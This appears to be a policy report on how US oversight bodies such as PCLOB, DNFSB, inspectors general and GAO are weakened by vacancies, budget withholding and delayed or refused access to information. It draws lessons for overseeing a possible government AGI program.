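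Republicans have a reasonable complaint about the council's Integrity Committee. In a July letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited GAO findings of "significant failures" in how the Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors general. Some conservatives had been critical since the Integrity Committee made allegations against Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general and a Trump nominee, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. These complaints could justify changing how the council investigates its members, but they are a weak reason to give its other work to OMB.

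### Weapons work during the shutdown

The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days. In a shutdown, agencies whose appropriations have run out must send most staff home but can keep "excepted" employees at work to protect life and property. The Energy Department furloughed most of NNSA's federal workforce for the first time in recent history, according to an April letter to the energy secretary from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026). The contractors who run the weapons sites kept working.

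NNSA normally has federal employees, called facility representatives, watch contractors' work directly. During the shutdown, each of its seven field offices decided who would stay. Six eventually kept facility representatives on for certain duties, but those duties did not always match the kind or amount of work contractors were doing. As a result, some contractors carried out significant nuclear work with little day-to-day federal observation.

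DNFSB treated its own resident inspectors as excepted from furlough, so they stayed at the sites throughout. But they could only partly make up for the missing federal staff. The board has resident inspectors at four of the seven NNSA sites. Judging by GAO's list of inspector postings, the other three are Livermore, Nevada and Sandia, where the board relies on engineers who report monthly.

In the letter, Patricia Lee, the board's only member, advised the department to arrange adequate federal oversight before any future shutdown. Lee sent it more than five months after the shutdown ended.

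The independent board was more reliable here than the program's own overseers, mainly because it had decided that its inspectors' work was essential. A government AGI program that relied on private developers could face the same problem if the developers' staff kept training models while the officials who supervise them were at home.

### Which budget protections help

A separate budget line makes a cut easier to notice but does not prevent it. The law requires budget requests to identify and justify the council's money separately, though Comer's bill would remove that requirement. The council also has its own account, which let OMB single it out but also helped senators see what had happened and object. Republican committee chairs seem to have had more effect than any budget rule, but a board cannot count on having such allies in the president's party.

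A right to send budget requests straight to Congress would expose the cuts that OMB makes before the president's budget comes out, but it would have done little in any of the cases above. Congress gave DNFSB less than the White House had asked for, and OMB disrupted PCLOB and the council after they had made their requests.

Multi-year money is more useful, and both boards already get two-year appropriations. Without them, PCLOB would have lost the money it could not spend in fiscal 2024. But OMB withheld the council's money although it never expired, and such money may be easier to withhold. If an appropriation expires on September 30, withholding it past that date cancels it, which would probably cause a legal fight. OMB could delay most of the council's money for a year without cancelling any of it.

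The council got most of its money from its members, but could not spend it until OMB apportioned it. A board that charged AI developers for inspections would also have to wait for OMB to apportion the fees, unless Congress exempted them.

Automatic release of a board's money would address that problem. While OMB was deferring most of the council's money, the council's direct appropriation arrived automatically under a general OMB bulletin. Congress could write a similar rule into a board's statute, such as by making a quarter of the appropriation available on the first day of each quarter. OMB might still withhold the money, but it would be breaking a specific law instead of using its discretion. Automatic release would not help in a shutdown, when there may be no new appropriation to release. To cover shutdowns, Congress could require a board's inspectors to keep working as long as the program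 they oversee keeps running.

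## How access to information is delayed or refused

A board with all its members and its full budget can still know little about the program it oversees. Almost everything it learns comes from the program's own staff, who choose which documents to send, how quickly to send them and which meetings the board can attend. PCLOB, DNFSB and the inspectors general have broad legal rights to information, but few remedies when a department ignores a request.

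### Who settles a dispute

| | PCLOB | DNFSB | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful grounds for refusal | Covert action; otherwise the refusal must be reasonable | The person asking lacks a clearance or has no need for the information | Another statute that expressly limits inspectors general; security grounds in some departments |
| Who settles a dispute | The head of the agency that refused | In practice, the energy secretary | The department's head |
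| What must follow a refusal | A complaint to the agency's head | Written notice, then reports to Congress from both sides | A complaint to the department's head, then a summary for Congress |

When a department refuses them access, all three bodies must complain to the head of that department. DNFSB has the strongest statutory wording. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires the secretary to provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary," so the board decides what access it needs.

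This right has two weaknesses. First, the lack of a clearance would justify a refusal, and the secretary decides who gets a clearance. Second, the contractors who run the weapons sites have to cooperate only as far as their contracts require or they agree to. An AGI program that relied on private developers would have this second weakness too, unless the government wrote the board's access into every contract.

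### The 2018 order

For two decades, a manual governed the daily contacts between DNFSB and the Energy Department. The two had written the first version together in 1996. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the board had become the de facto regulator of everything the department did, including work unrelated to national security, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The department then drafted a replacement for the manual without the board. It showed the board a draft on April 26, 2018, and 18 days later issued it as Order 140.1.

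The directors had a fair point that a board created to advise should not end up regulating. But the order went much further than separating the two roles:

- It left out the words "as the Board considers necessary," so the department would decide what the board needed to see.
- It let the department withhold draft documents and close meetings at which officials were still deliberating.
- It excluded facilities that the department itself had placed in its lower hazard categories.
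- It defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which left the sites' own workers out of the board's remit.

GAO found that the statute contained no exceptions for drafts or for low-hazard facilities. The new definition of the public also broke with long practice, because the department had accepted at least seven of the board's recommendations on worker safety since 1990. The board's staff estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29% of the department's defense nuclear facilities (DNFSB, 2018). In a September letter to the energy secretary, the board offered to help revise the order if he suspended it (DNFSB, 2018). He replied in December that the order did not hinder the board's work.

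By then the order had already reduced the board's access. In May 2018 NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, began shutting the board's staff out of safety deliberations at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle the weapons. The staff had attended such meetings since 1993. In April 2019 board member Joyce Connery described being turned away twice in a row at an unnamed site as a "140 roadblock" (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

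Documents also arrived more slowly at some sites, probably because of approval procedures rather than the number of requests or hostility within NNSA. GAO compared two offices at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The cleanup office, which let contractors answer the board directly, handled the vast majority of about 3,700 requests between January 2017 and July 2020. NNSA's office received only about 550, but five senior managers reviewed every document, and its median response time rose more. At Los Alamos, the cleanup office required central approval and became slow, while NNSA let contractors reply.

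### Congress's reply

In the defense act of December 2019, Congress rejected most of the order. It replaced the board's "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access," regardless of the hazard category the department assigns to a facility. It confirmed that the board's mission covers workers and that the board may see deliberative material. It also required that refusals be reported to Congress every six months. The department issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020. By then, NNSA had already let the board's staff back into the Pantex deliberations on a trial basis.

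The secretary may refuse information to "any person" who does not need it for that person's duties, and the scope of this clause remained ambiguous. The board reads it as a rule about individuals, so a fire engineer might be refused a weapon's design, but the board could always send someone who needed it. Some of the department's lawyers told GAO that the clause allows broader refusals, but did not explain how much broader. GAO recommended a written agreement to settle the question, and the department and the board signed a memorandum in 2022.

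Relations seem to have been calmer for a while. The board reported no refusals for 2021 (Weapons Complex Monitor, *DOE Didn’t Say ‘No’ to DNFSB in 2021, MOU Still in Works*, 2022) and none for the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025).

### January 2026: no refusals, five problems

On January 6, 2026, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the secretary had not formally denied it any information in the previous six months. The same letter listed five problems, most of them requests or commitments that the department had not met on time. Three safety standards and orders that the department had promised in response to a board recommendation were up to a year late. The department also had not scheduled a briefing, due in August 2025, on how it would keep its own safety oversight adequate and independent while it reorganized.

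The most serious case concerned an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists use explosives to test plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The board's staff spent five months trying to discuss their concerns about fire protection there with NNSA. In the meantime, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from requirements on fire suppression and workers' safety, although NNSA's own experts had concluded that such an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board's advice could no longer influence the decision, even though nobody had refused the board anything.

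The Department of Energy (2026) gave Congress a more favorable account in May. In fiscal 2025, it answered 181 requests from the board with more than 3,000 documents, took part in 12 meetings or briefings, and completed its responses to 13 reporting requirements. Board members toured the Nevada laboratory in August 2025, during the months when their staff could not get a discussion of its fire protection.

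Both accounts can be accurate. The department said how many requests it had answered, but not how many it had received or how long it took to answer them. It made a similar defense in 2020, pointing to more than 4,000 documents it had provided since issuing the order that kept the board out of meetings. Its May report also covers events only through September 2025, before the worst of the dispute. The report's table of the board's reporting requirements omits two letters, from July and August 2025, that the board says went unanswered, although the answers were due within the period the report covers.

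The department said it had paused work on standards and directives, including those it had promised the board, to address executive orders. This plausibly explains the late standards, but not why NNSA would not discuss fire protection.

### July 2026: eight refusals

In the first half of 2026, the department began to refuse access openly. DNFSB (2026) told Congress on July 10 of eight explicit refusals and called its access problems "the most significant in its history." Several ended access that the board's staff had had for years. The board traced some of the refusals to a March 10 memorandum from the department's senior leadership, which the board considered inconsistent with its statute.

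NNSA's stated reasons are revealing:

| What NNSA withheld | The reason it gave |
|---|---|
| A regular call on which its sites share safety problems | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Weekly reports from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee | They contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| Expert reviews supporting two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex | They were "intended strictly for internal purposes" |
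| The schedule of plutonium experiments in Nevada | It went beyond the board's "specific mission and operational focus" |

The first three reasons match neither ground in the statute. The fourth comes closest, since the department could argue that the board does not need a schedule covering work outside its remit. But that argument depends on the broad reading of "any person" that the board has always rejected, and the experiments take place in defense nuclear facilities, which the board exists to oversee.

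In 2019 Congress let the board see deliberative material but forbade it to publish any. Congress had considered a better argument for keeping some deliberations private, that engineers may be more candid about a half-finished design when no outsider is taking notes. Early access also benefits the program, because a safety flaw is much cheaper to fix on a drawing than in a finished building.

NNSA also stopped one of the board's reviews without refusing to cooperate. The board was examining the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. NNSA took part in two sessions, then paused its cooperation on March 11 while it considered whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction. Four months later, it had not given an answer. With no deadline for deciding jurisdiction, a department can stop an inquiry without having to defend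 a refusal.

Five of the eight refusals involved the Nevada site, where the department also cut off the board's access to databases and regular meetings. The board has no resident inspector in Nevada, so its staff depend more on documents and calls there than at Pantex or Los Alamos. The dispute was still in the news in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the schedules, databases and unredacted reports the board lacked.

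The department did not immediately comment on the July letter, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). In 2020, the board wrote to the secretary about overdue documents at two sites and received most of them soon afterwards. The difference could be because the board had more members then and has lacked a quorum since early 2025, but it could equally be because the department's attitude has changed.

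The board could in theory issue a subpoena, but under the U.S. Code's *Powers of Board*, only the chair or a member the chair designates may sign one. Patricia Lee, the only remaining member, signed the 2026 letters to Congress as "Board Member." Unless a previous chair designated her to sign subpoenas, the board may have lost the power to issue them when it lost its chair.

### Why delay is safer than refusal

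Delay benefits a department because the reporting duty that Congress wrote covers written requests that the secretary denies on one of two lawful grounds. On a strict reading, the department could avoid the duty by answering late, refusing by telephone, having a junior official refuse, or giving a reason that the statute does not recognize. The last of these is perverse because an unlawful refusal would escape the scrutiny that a lawful one gets.

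On April 29, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked the energy secretary either to explain how his department would fulfill the board's outstanding information requests or to confirm formally that he was denying them (DNFSB, 2026). It gave him 30 days. When he had not replied by July, the board told Congress that it regarded the overdue requests as "constructively denied." The documents it had not received included a completed study of plutonium pit production and draft changes to the rules that protect workers from radiation.

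This was a sensible way to make the delays visible, but the board had to wait months before it could credibly call a delay a denial. By then the department had already acted in at least one more case. The board's staff had asked for a list of regulations the department might allow to expire, with an answer due by December 18, 2025. The department never sent the list, and in May 2026 it issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations.

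The board may have missed a larger set of changes in the same way. In March, it requested drafts of the safety standards that the department was revising (DNFSB, 2026), and it had not received them by July. On August 13, the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the changes weaken safety and federal oversight. An investigation might reveal what went wrong, but the board was supposed to advise the department before it made the changes.

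### Inspectors general: better wording, with a security exception

Inspectors general had a similar dispute over access, which led Congress to strengthen their right to records. From 2010, the FBI withheld some records, such as grand jury and wiretap material, from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other statutes restricted who could see them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed in 2015 that those statutes could limit the inspector general's access. Congress overrode that opinion with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which lets inspectors general see all of their department's records unless a statute expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

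The 2016 act also requires an inspector general's half-yearly report to Congress to describe any incident in which the department restricted or "significantly delayed" access, along with the department's justification. The inspector general decides which delays are significant, so a department cannot avoid being reported simply by delaying access instead of refusing it. Adding the same wording to DNFSB's statute would strengthen it.

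This rule works only if the inspector general is willing to complain, and acting inspectors general may hesitate after what happened to René Rocque at the Education Department.

The act left in place the security exceptions for the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security Departments. A department head who uses one to stop an investigation must notify Congress but not the public, so outsiders may never learn of it. A head who wants to avoid even that attention can leave the inspector general's requests unanswered, and Congress may not hear about it until the next half-yearly report.

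A whistleblower complaint from 2019 shows how little an inspector general can do when a senior official refuses to release information. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, judged the complaint, which concerned President Trump, to be credible and urgent. The law gave the acting intelligence director seven days to send such a complaint to Congress. The director withheld it because Justice Department lawyers had advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson could tell the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, but not what was in it. Congress received it about two weeks later, after a public outcry. If Atkinson had not told the committees about the complaint, they might not have known to ask for it.

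### Secrecy review before publication

A board that gets the information it wants may still need permission to publish it, because the agency that classified a fact normally decides whether to release it. PCLOB therefore has to submit its drafts to the agencies it is criticizing, and they can delay a report by reviewing it slowly. The board can put the secret parts in a classified annex, or it can classify the whole report, which Congress and the president can then read but voters cannot. It classified the whole of its report on the CIA, which it completed before losing its quorum in 2017.

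PCLOB depends on the agencies' goodwill at every stage. Its members and staff need security clearances, which the executive branch grants. Nobody has to tell Congress when an agency refuses a request, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies have cooperated fully or PCLOB has chosen not to complain. PCLOB may keep quiet about refusals because a public quarrel could damage the goodwill it depends on.

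In July 2026 DNFSB also stopped posting many of its technical reports, including its resident inspectors' weekly reports and its monthly site reports, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The board said on its website that it was working with the department "on the document sensitivity review process." *Exchange Monitor* did not report who had asked for the pause. The staff could keep producing these reports without a quorum, and the reports gave people living near the sites a regular account of safety problems.

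The ban on publishing deliberative material may make this worse. Congress meant the ban to make wider access acceptable to the department, but it also lets the department limit what the board can publish by labeling more of its ordinary safety documents as deliberative. The board could still lawfully see those documents.

Deadlines would help with both problems. Congress could treat a department's failure to answer a request within 30 days as a denial, which both sides would have to report. It could also let a board send its full report to the relevant committees as soon as a secrecy review runs past a fixed date. An AGI board would need shorter deadlines than the DNFSB, because a program could train and deploy a new model in the six months between reports to Congress.

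## What the boards achieve at full strength and when depleted

Vacancies and denied access to documents matter only if the boards did something useful when they had members and access. PCLOB is an unusually good test case because it has reviewed the same surveillance program both when it had five members and when it had one. It also told the government in 2014 that another major program was unlawful, and Congress ended that program the following year.

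### The phone-records report of 2014

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The government based the collection on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A bipartisan group of senators asked PCLOB to investigate.

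The board had all five members when it reported in January 2014, and three of them concluded that the program was unlawful. In their view, the word "relevant" in the law could not cover nearly every call record in the country. The law also let the FBI obtain records, but under the program the NSA was receiving them. The three members had access to classified cases and found none in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. They recommended ending the program.

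Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins dissented. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, since judges of the secret surveillance court had repeatedly accepted it. They wanted to keep the program but with stronger privacy rules, and they objected to judging it only by past successes because the program might help stop a future attack. They supported most of the board's other recommendations.

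Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The brief by Members of Congress calls the report "instrumental" in that decision. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the report, and senators from both parties quoted it on the floor. Supporters of reform relied especially on its finding that the program had produced little useful intelligence.

The report was one cause among several. Snowden's disclosures came first, and a review group appointed by President Obama had already criticized the program. An appeals court ruled the program unlawful weeks before Congress voted, and Section 215 was about to expire. PCLOB gave Congress a detailed public account, from people who had seen the classified evidence, of what the program did and how little it had achieved. The surveillance court had approved the program for years without publishing such an account.

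### The CIA program that senators had not heard about

PCLOB probably made a bigger difference to a less famous CIA program. Over several years, the board reviewed three counterterrorism activities under Executive Order 12333, which covers most surveillance abroad. One of its classified reports described a CIA bulk collection program. Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote in April 2021 that the agency had withheld the program's full extent even from the Senate Intelligence Committee until the board delivered that report.

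At the senators' request, the CIA declassified parts of the board's work in February 2022, including recommendations written by PCLOB's staff. The staff wanted CIA analysts to write down a justification whenever they searched the data for information about an American, so that auditors could check the searches. At a public hearing the next month, Wyden asked the CIA's director, William Burns, to commit to this change. Burns promised to make it within six months, and a year later he told Congress that the CIA had made it.

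This case supports both sides of the argument about depleted boards. The staff could write a recommendation good enough for the CIA to adopt. But the recommendation took effect only after senators had pressed for its release and questioned the director in public. The senators knew about the program because the board had reported on it.

### The split of 2023

PCLOB first reviewed Section 702 in 2014 and found the program lawful and valuable but recommended changes. Under Section 702, the government collects foreign targets' messages without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Analysts can then search the collected data for an American's name, phone number or email address, also without a warrant, and the main dispute is about these searches.

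The board's second report, published in September 2023, was nearly 300 pages long. All five members thought the program was valuable and that Congress should renew it. Three members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, wanted to require the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' information. Representative Zoe Lofgren told the House that the board had found little justification for the close to five million such searches the FBI ran between 2019 and 2022.

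Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno disagreed and opposed the requirement for court approval. They thought the searches had real security value, for example in finding Americans whom foreign hackers had targeted. Instead of court approval, they proposed tighter FBI rules and better audits. They also proposed allowing checks of visa applicants against the data and creating a new crime of leaking Americans' information.

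Congress renewed the program in April 2024 for two years and took ideas from both groups.

| Who made the recommendations | Number made | Wholly or partly enacted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The three-member majority | 19 | 6 |
| The two-member minority | 7 | 4 |

The brief by Members of Congress describes this as "almost half" of the recommendations, but its own table lists 10 of 26, or 38%. Some of those ten wrote existing FBI practice into law. The majority's most important idea, a warrant requirement, failed as an amendment in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

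The minority therefore got a larger share of its proposals into law than the majority did. This is good evidence that a divided board is valuable. Legislators who distrusted the FBI and legislators who wanted to protect the program could both find expert arguments in the same report, and each side had to answer the other's arguments.

### The staff report of 2026

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the board's third review of the program, came out on April 2, 18 days before Section 702 was due to expire. Williams was the only member left, but the board had approved the project in December 2024, so the staff could finish it.

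The staff examined what had changed since 2023. They reviewed classified material and received briefings from the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Justice Department. They also sent a longer classified version of their report to the White House, the agencies and Congress. They concluded that the program remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working, though it was too early to judge them fully. The Justice Department had found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans' information in the year after the reforms followed the rules.

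The report emphasizes that these searches fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025. Its yearly figures are less reassuring.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms the FBI used to find Americans' information | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| FBI searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organizations | Not available | 227 | 839 |
| FBI searches run in batches | Not available | 673 | 3,486 |
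| Share of articles in the president's daily intelligence brief that used the program | Not given | 59% | 63% |

The decline was over by 2024, and the number of search terms then rose by a third. Searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures nearly quadrupled. The FBI told the staff that it had not formally studied why, but suggested "significant operational need" and greater familiarity with the rules as reasons. The staff published the figures and the explanation but did not pursue the matter much further, as three of the board's members in 2023 probably would have.

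The compliance rate also leaves out some searches. Since 2014 an FBI computer system had offered analysts a filter that narrowed their results to particular people. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that using the filter counted as a new search. Until then the system had not recorded these searches or prompted analysts for the required approval, and the auditors could check only the searches that the FBI had identified. The staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed analysts part of what they had already found. That is plausible, but nobody can count how often analysts used the filter.

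The report has no numbered recommendations, but it suggests that Congress or the administration prioritize funding an overhaul of the FBI's surveillance systems. It also raises the concern that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline may be discouraging agents from making lawful searches, which it says "should be run." FBI witnesses had raised the same concern with the Justice Department's inspector general, based mostly on anecdotes.

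The public version of the staff report gives Congress little information about how the government has used the 2024 law's wider definition of companies that must help with surveillance. Critics feared that the definition could cover landlords and laundromats, and the Justice Department promised to use it only for one type of technology company. Members of Congress wanted PCLOB to find out what kinds of business had received orders and what information the government had obtained from them. The report records the department's statement that it is keeping its promise. The classified version may contain more.

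The 2026 report's choice of subjects also resembles the minority's position in 2023. Williams and DiZinno had wanted the government to check visa applicants against the data, and the 2026 report questions whether the checks on travelers go as far as Congress intended. It does not return to the majority's proposal for court approval. Williams was entitled to express these views as a Senate-confirmed member, but readers in 2026 could not compare them with three other members' views in the same volume, as readers in 2023 could.

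### How people received it

Supporters of the program welcomed the report. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, said the report made "a strong case" for renewal and should help members of Congress who wanted to know whether the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the findings to "an independent and bipartisan agency," so some readers may not have learned that the board had only one member left.

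Civil liberties groups rejected the report. "This is not a real PCLOB report, it's a BethCLOB report," Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nextgov. The American Civil Liberties Union called Williams hostile to civil liberties concerns, and the libertarian Cato Institute called the report a solo publication. PCLOB replied that its staff were still producing professional reports under rules the board adopted when it had a quorum.

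The critics are right that the report was not the judgment of an independent, multi-member board, but that does not make its findings worthless. The inspector general and the surveillance court had both concluded in 2025 that the FBI was following the rules better than before. The staff also published facts the administration might have preferred to leave out, including the rise in sensitive searches and limits on what members of Congress may do when they attend the court.

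Newer evidence may contradict the report's optimism. Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues on April 13 that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems" in a March opinion. The opinion was still classified, so most of Congress could not tell how serious the problems were. The public staff report relied on procedures and court opinions from 2025 and earlier, and without a quorum the board could not open a new inquiry into the court's findings.

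### What Congress did

Congress did not renew the program in time. In April, Republicans who wanted more privacy protection defeated five-year and 18-month extensions, and Congress passed a ten-day one instead. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress extended the program by only 45 more days (Michigan Public, 2026).

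A further extension failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, and Section 702 expired the next day.

Surveillance has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. That will happen on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to do so through the annual defense bill, but the law was still lapsed as of December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA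 Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much PCLOB's condition contributed to this. Democratic support collapsed in the spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily, and that probably mattered much more than any report. But the administration badly wanted renewal, and it had dismissed Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc, the three people whose approval would have done the most to persuade doubters. If they had found that the 2024 reforms were working, Democrats would have had more reason to believe it.

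### One recommendation that changed nuclear safety and one that did not

DNFSB's effects are harder to see, because its successes are mostly accidents that did not happen. Its most far-reaching advice was probably Recommendation 95-2, from October 1995. The board urged the Energy Department to combine its many separate safety programs into one system for planning hazardous work.

The department accepted the advice and built a system it calls Integrated Safety Management. Before work begins, a contractor defines the job, analyzes the hazards and decides how to control them. The contractor then uses what workers learn on the job to improve the next one. The department required the system in its contracts for running the weapons sites, which made the advice binding on the contractors.

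The board had less success in 2019 with the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board was concerned that a fire or explosion could expose many nearby workers to dangerous doses of radiation, and it recommended better protection for them. Energy Secretary Rick Perry rejected the recommendation that September, arguing that improvements already under way were enough. The board reaffirmed its recommendation in December but had no power to enforce it.

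Perry at least had to give reasons, which Congress or a later secretary could question. As the only remaining member, Patricia Lee cannot obtain even a statement of reasons.

### Slow, quarrelsome and costly

Critics have a good case that the boards are slow. PCLOB planned a public report on Executive Order 12333 for the end of 2016 and published a 26-page overview in 2021. Its first two reports on Section 702 came nine years apart. PCLOB lacked a quorum for part of both periods, and security reviews take time, but a legislator who needs an answer still has to wait. An AGI board would need to publish short findings often and keep long studies for questions that change slowly.

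The charge of quarrelling is strongest against DNFSB. In June 2017, when the board had all five members, its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish it. He called the board a relic of the Cold War and argued that the Energy Department could oversee its own safety. Sullivan resigned in early 2018 after the proposal became public. That August the acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, pushed through a plan to cut the staff by about a third, but Congress blocked it.

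These quarrels, which the outside reviews of 2018 also criticized, show that a board may still not work even when all its seats are filled. A president can also weaken a board by appointing members who do not believe in its mission, and a rule against dismissing members would not prevent that.

But disagreement doesn't necessarily make a board dysfunctional. PCLOB's members split three to two in 2014 and again in 2023, and both times they finished the report and published the dissents. DNFSB's members, by contrast, were fighting over whether and how their own agency should exist. Its later members worked together without the same open conflict, which suggests that the trouble came mainly from the people rather than from having five seats.

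Cost is the weakest of the three complaints, since DNFSB's budget is tiny beside that of the weapons program and PCLOB's is smaller still. The larger burden falls on the programs, whose staff have to answer questions and change their plans. This burden should be weighed against the benefits, which are hard to measure because nobody knows what accidents would have happened without the board.

### Europe's stake in PCLOB

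European companies and regulators also depend on PCLOB. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In the second case it found that the surveillance went further than strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

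President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, lists 12 purposes for which agencies may collect communications, and forbids four others. It also set up a review court inside the executive branch to hear Europeans' complaints. In the order, Biden asked PCLOB to review the complaints system every year and to check whether the agencies had changed their procedures to match the new rules. The European Commission relied partly on this oversight when it approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Thousands of companies now use the framework to move data across the Atlantic.

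The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, in the first ruling on it since the dismissals. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had asked the judges to annul it, partly because he doubted the independence of the new American court. The judges considered only the facts as of July 2023, when the Commission approved the framework, so the dismissals of 2025 could not change the result. They also stressed that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or withdraw its approval if the protection weakens. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the earlier arrangements.

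The Commission said in 2025 that it was monitoring the situation and that the framework remained in force. Its position is defensible, because Biden's order and the review court both survived the change of administration. PCLOB has also continued some of the work. Later in September 2025 it published a review of the agencies' new procedures, and its press page shows that Williams spoke in Venice in April 2026 about international cooperation on data. But one member and the staff now do the checking that was the job of a bipartisan board when the Commission approved the framework.

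In principle this gives Europe considerable leverage, since suspending the framework would hurt large American companies. It would also hurt the European businesses that use their services, which is probably one reason the Commission has been cautious. The threat has not persuaded the White House to fill any seats. Foreign governments that wanted assurances about an American AGI program might also have a formal right to withdraw but strong reasons not to use it.

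## Oversight bodies the president cannot dismiss

Congress and the courts have their own overseers, whom the president cannot dismiss, and some have dealt with secret or dangerous programs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve certain kinds of surveillance. All three have been better protected from the president than PCLOB, but each has been weaker in some other way.

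### GAO: one 15-year term

Congress created GAO in 1921 as part of the legislative branch. It has about 3,000 employees. It produced the studies of DNFSB's vacancies and of the Energy Department's 2018 order on access. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a single 15-year term.

The president cannot remove a comptroller general, as the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026) explains in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* Congress can do so by impeachment, or by a joint resolution on grounds such as permanent disability, neglect of duty or a felony. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. These rules protect the comptroller general from both a hostile president and a hostile Congress, but a president could also veto a resolution to remove a comptroller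 general who was too friendly to the White House.

Federal agencies must give GAO the records it needs to examine their work and spending. If an agency refuses, the comptroller general can make a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. But the White House can block a lawsuit over some records, including internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. A court may also dismiss the suit. When GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, a judge ruled that the comptroller general had no standing, and GAO did not appeal.

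GAO's access is weakest in intelligence work. It stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough access. Under current law, it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In a 2011 directive, the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally excluded intelligence collection, analysis and budgets from its reviews. If a president designated a secret AGI program as an intelligence activity, GAO could request the program's records but could not sue to get them.

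### Rulings on withheld money

GAO's most prominent work since 2025 has been on impoundment, which it defines as any act or omission by the executive branch that delays or withholds money Congress has approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may ask Congress to cancel spending and may withhold the money for 45 days while it decides. If Congress has not agreed by then, the president must release the money.

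GAO has found repeated violations. In *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025), it ruled against the agency that funds museums and libraries, which had never answered GAO's requests for information. GAO relied instead on sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data. This method works for library grants because the recipients notice when the money stops and can say so in court. It would be much less useful for a classified program, which leaves few public traces.

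The following month, in *Department of Energy* (2025), GAO found that the department had broken the same law by delaying money for a schools program. GAO emphasized that its role was procedural and that it took no position on the policy.

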